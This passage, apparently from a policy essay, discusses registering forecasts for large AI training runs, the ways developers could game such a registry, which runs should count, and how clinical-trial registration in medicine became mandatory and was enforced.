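Even an honestly run registry can hold useless forecasts. thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a mandatory risk report that a determined company would find hard to game, and points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California's law and kept another as its actual policy. A company could likewise register a cautious forecast and make its decisions with a better one. METR found a similar gap between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, concluding that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to Boston 25 News. To close such gaps, the rules could require a company to register the forecast its executives saw when they approved the run, and an auditor could compare the two.

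A developer can make its forecasts easy to get right by choosing a predictable measure, such as its own loss or a benchmark on which every strong model already scores above 95 percent, or by giving very wide ranges. The interval score penalises wide ranges, and comparing each forecast with a simple baseline removes the credit for easy measures. Neither makes a developer forecast the abilities that outsiders worry about, so somebody else has to choose at least some of the measures. A regulator could publish a list of tests each year and require a forecast for every one. A developer that doesn't know how its model will score would enter a very wide range.

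A developer that finishes several models could report selectively, publishing forecasts only for those that turned out as expected. Outsiders often don't know how many models there are. METR learned of three that Anthropic had finished between July and October 2026 without releasing them, and of another from 2022, according to The Indian Express. Nothing suggests that Anthropic was hiding failures, since the newer models were among its most capable. But if a registration rule covered only released models, a company could choose which forecasts to publish after seeing the results. The rule should therefore apply when a run starts. Publishing results for an unreleased model is evidently possible. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, gives one of the three a score of 62.8 percent on a test of how well a model could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3 percent for Claude Mythos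 5.

A developer whose run is heading for a loss of 2.2545 instead of the predicted 2.250 could train for longer to match the prediction. With the constants from the section on scoring, closing that gap would take about 18 percent more compute. On a large run, few companies would pay that much to make a forecast look good. If the run is heading for a better loss than predicted, the developer can match the prediction at no extra cost by stopping early, but it would have a worse model to sell. An easier way is to save many versions of the model near the end of training and report whichever one comes closest. The registered forecast should therefore fix the compute at which the developer will measure the loss, and an auditor should take the measurement from that point in the run.

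Engineers also change runs for good reasons, and a rule that penalised every repair would be harmful. Medical researchers face a similar problem when patients stop taking their assigned treatment. They usually analyse every patient as part of the group they were originally assigned to, so researchers can't quietly drop the patients who did badly. A developer could likewise score every run against its original forecast, list the changes made to the run, and give a revised forecast as a separate entry.

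**Abandoned runs.** Suppose a developer starts ten runs, stops the four that have fallen furthest behind their forecasts, and finishes the other six close to theirs. It can truthfully report that all its finished runs met their forecasts, although only six of the ten runs did. Stopping a disappointing run makes commercial sense, so it would not show that the developer meant to deceive. The remedy is for the registry to give every run a final status and for each forecast to include the expected loss at several points during training. The developer could then score a stopped run at the last point it reached. These intermediate forecasts are harder to make, because a scaling law fitted to finished runs predicts only the final loss. This difficulty may partly explain why the early results from Marin's largest run missed its official law by 0.058 on average.

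### Which runs would count

A registration rule has to define a large run, and the obvious measure is compute. The thresholds in existing laws are easy to apply because developers know their compute budgets in advance. But the 10^26 FLOP threshold in the two state laws would have missed most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some of the most capable models in the world. A threshold of 10^23 FLOPs would cover all of them, but also Marin's runs and many runs that pose no conceivable danger.

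Any fixed threshold would also go out of date. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year (an invented rate), in two years a run of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOPs would produce a model as capable as one that takes 10^26 FLOPs today. Regulators would have to lower the threshold to a ninth of its original value to keep covering the same abilities.

Alternatively, the rule could compare each run with the developer's own history, for instance by including any run that uses more than a tenth of the compute of the developer's largest run so far. This threshold would rise as budgets grow. It would need a minimum size to avoid burdening small laboratories whose largest runs are small, and it could still miss a low-compute run that uses a much better method.

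A rule based on expected ability would deal with that problem. A developer would have to register a run if it expected the resulting model to beat its best existing one on an agreed index. The developer would need a rough forecast to know whether the rule applied, but any company about to spend a large sum on a model already has some expectation of what it will get. The obvious way to evade the rule would be to predict a mediocre model. If the model then turned out to be the company's best, the registry could record a missed forecast with no range, the worst possible entry. This seems the most promising option, though it depends on agreement about the index.

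Such a rule would also have to cover post-training. OpenAI's o3 had almost the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o but was far more capable, so a rule limited to pretraining would not have covered the improvement.

### How medicine made registration standard

Clinical trials had the same problems, and they show how a voluntary practice can become compulsory. In 1997 the US Congress ordered a public registry of trials for serious diseases, which opened in 2000 as ClinicalTrials.gov. Many companies ignored it or filled in only part of the form. In June 2004 New York's attorney general sued the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, accusing it of concealing unfavourable trials of the antidepressant paroxetine in children.

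In September of that year, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its member journals, which included the most prestigious in medicine, would stop considering unregistered trials. For trials that began after July 1, 2005, researchers had to register before they enrolled the first patient. *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* (Zarin, Tse and Ide, 2005) reports that the policy raised the number of registered trials from 13,153 to 22,714 in five months. Drug companies needed to publish in these journals to persuade doctors, and academics needed to publish in them to advance their careers, so the editors could impose the rule without help from the state.

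Companies objected on grounds of secrecy here too, and wanted to delay publishing five items they considered commercially sensitive, including the primary outcome, the main measure used to judge the treatment. In 2006 the World Health Organization decided that researchers should disclose every item when they register a trial.

A 2007 US law required many trials to be registered and their results to be reported, normally within a year of the trial's completion. Violators risked fines of up to $10,000 a day. Unlike the journals, the law allowed registration up to 21 days after the first patient enrolled.

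The best-known evidence that registration changed what researchers reported is *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015), which examined 55 large heart disease trials funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 published later, all of which were registered. We would expect such a drop if researchers had previously chosen their primary outcome after seeing the data. But standard care had also improved over those decades, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit, so registration may account for only part of the drop.

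Researchers kept switching outcomes, however. *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Mathieu, Boutron and colleagues, 2009) found that 46 of 147 adequately registered trials were published with a primary outcome that differed from the registered one. The team could determine which result the change favoured in 23 of the 46, and in 19 of those it favoured a statistically significant result.

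The journals did little to police this. In the COMPare project, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked 67 new trials in five leading journals against their registrations or protocols, and wrote to the editors about the 58 that had misreported their outcomes. The journals published 23 of these letters. The legal duty to report results also worked only moderately well. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) found that 41 percent of 4,209 trials had reported on time and 64 percent had reported at all, and at that point the government had not fined anyone.

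A registry for AI would therefore need money both to collect forecasts and to compare them with results. The comparison should be easier than in medicine, because a registered loss forecast contains a number that a program could score. A trial registration names the outcome that researchers will measure but usually doesn't predict its value, so a checker has to read the article and decide whether the outcome is still the same.

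### Who could enforce it in AI

AI has no equivalent of the medical journals, because a company can release a model to hundreds of millions of people without publishing a paper. Academic conferences could require researchers who propose a forecasting method to register predictions for models that don't exist yet, which would improve a literature that consists mostly of backtests. Public bodies that give researchers free compute could set a similar condition. Neither measure would cover the largest commercial runs. Benchmark organisations could mark which developers had registered a forecast, but excluding the leading models would make their rankings useless.

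Investors have more influence now that Anthropic's shares, like those of Microsoft and Google's parent company, trade publicly. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* criticises Anthropic's announcement that it had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, because nobody outside the company had seen the original date. But the article accepts that there probably was a delay. Anthropic's October prospectus had already mentioned one of more than a month, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. If a listed company stated in its annual report that it had registered a forecast for every run above a certain size, it would have a strong reason to make sure the statement was true. California's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk might add some pressure if a forecast concerned dangerous abilities.

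The most direct route to a norm is probably through the EU's Code of Practice. Companies that sign it already estimate when they will reach the next risk tier and regularly review their safety frameworks. The code could also require them to compare their earlier estimates with what happened and to add a forecast for each large run. Signing would still be voluntary, and Meta has refused. In the United States, Amodei's outline would give lawmakers a chance to require forecasts before training, but it is not yet a bill.

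Companies also imitate one another. Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the firms they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. He says that after a few such messages, those firms usually become more interested in the practice. Registration could spread this way if enough sought-after researchers cared about it. But thezvi worries that candidates may name whatever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about.

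OpenAI published its loss curve on November 22, 2026, and within two weeks Microsoft and Anthropic had released loss figures of their own, though no law or journal required it. This carried little risk, because a developer that reports the measured loss of a finished model makes no prediction that could turn out wrong. None of the three companies published a registered forecast for its next model.
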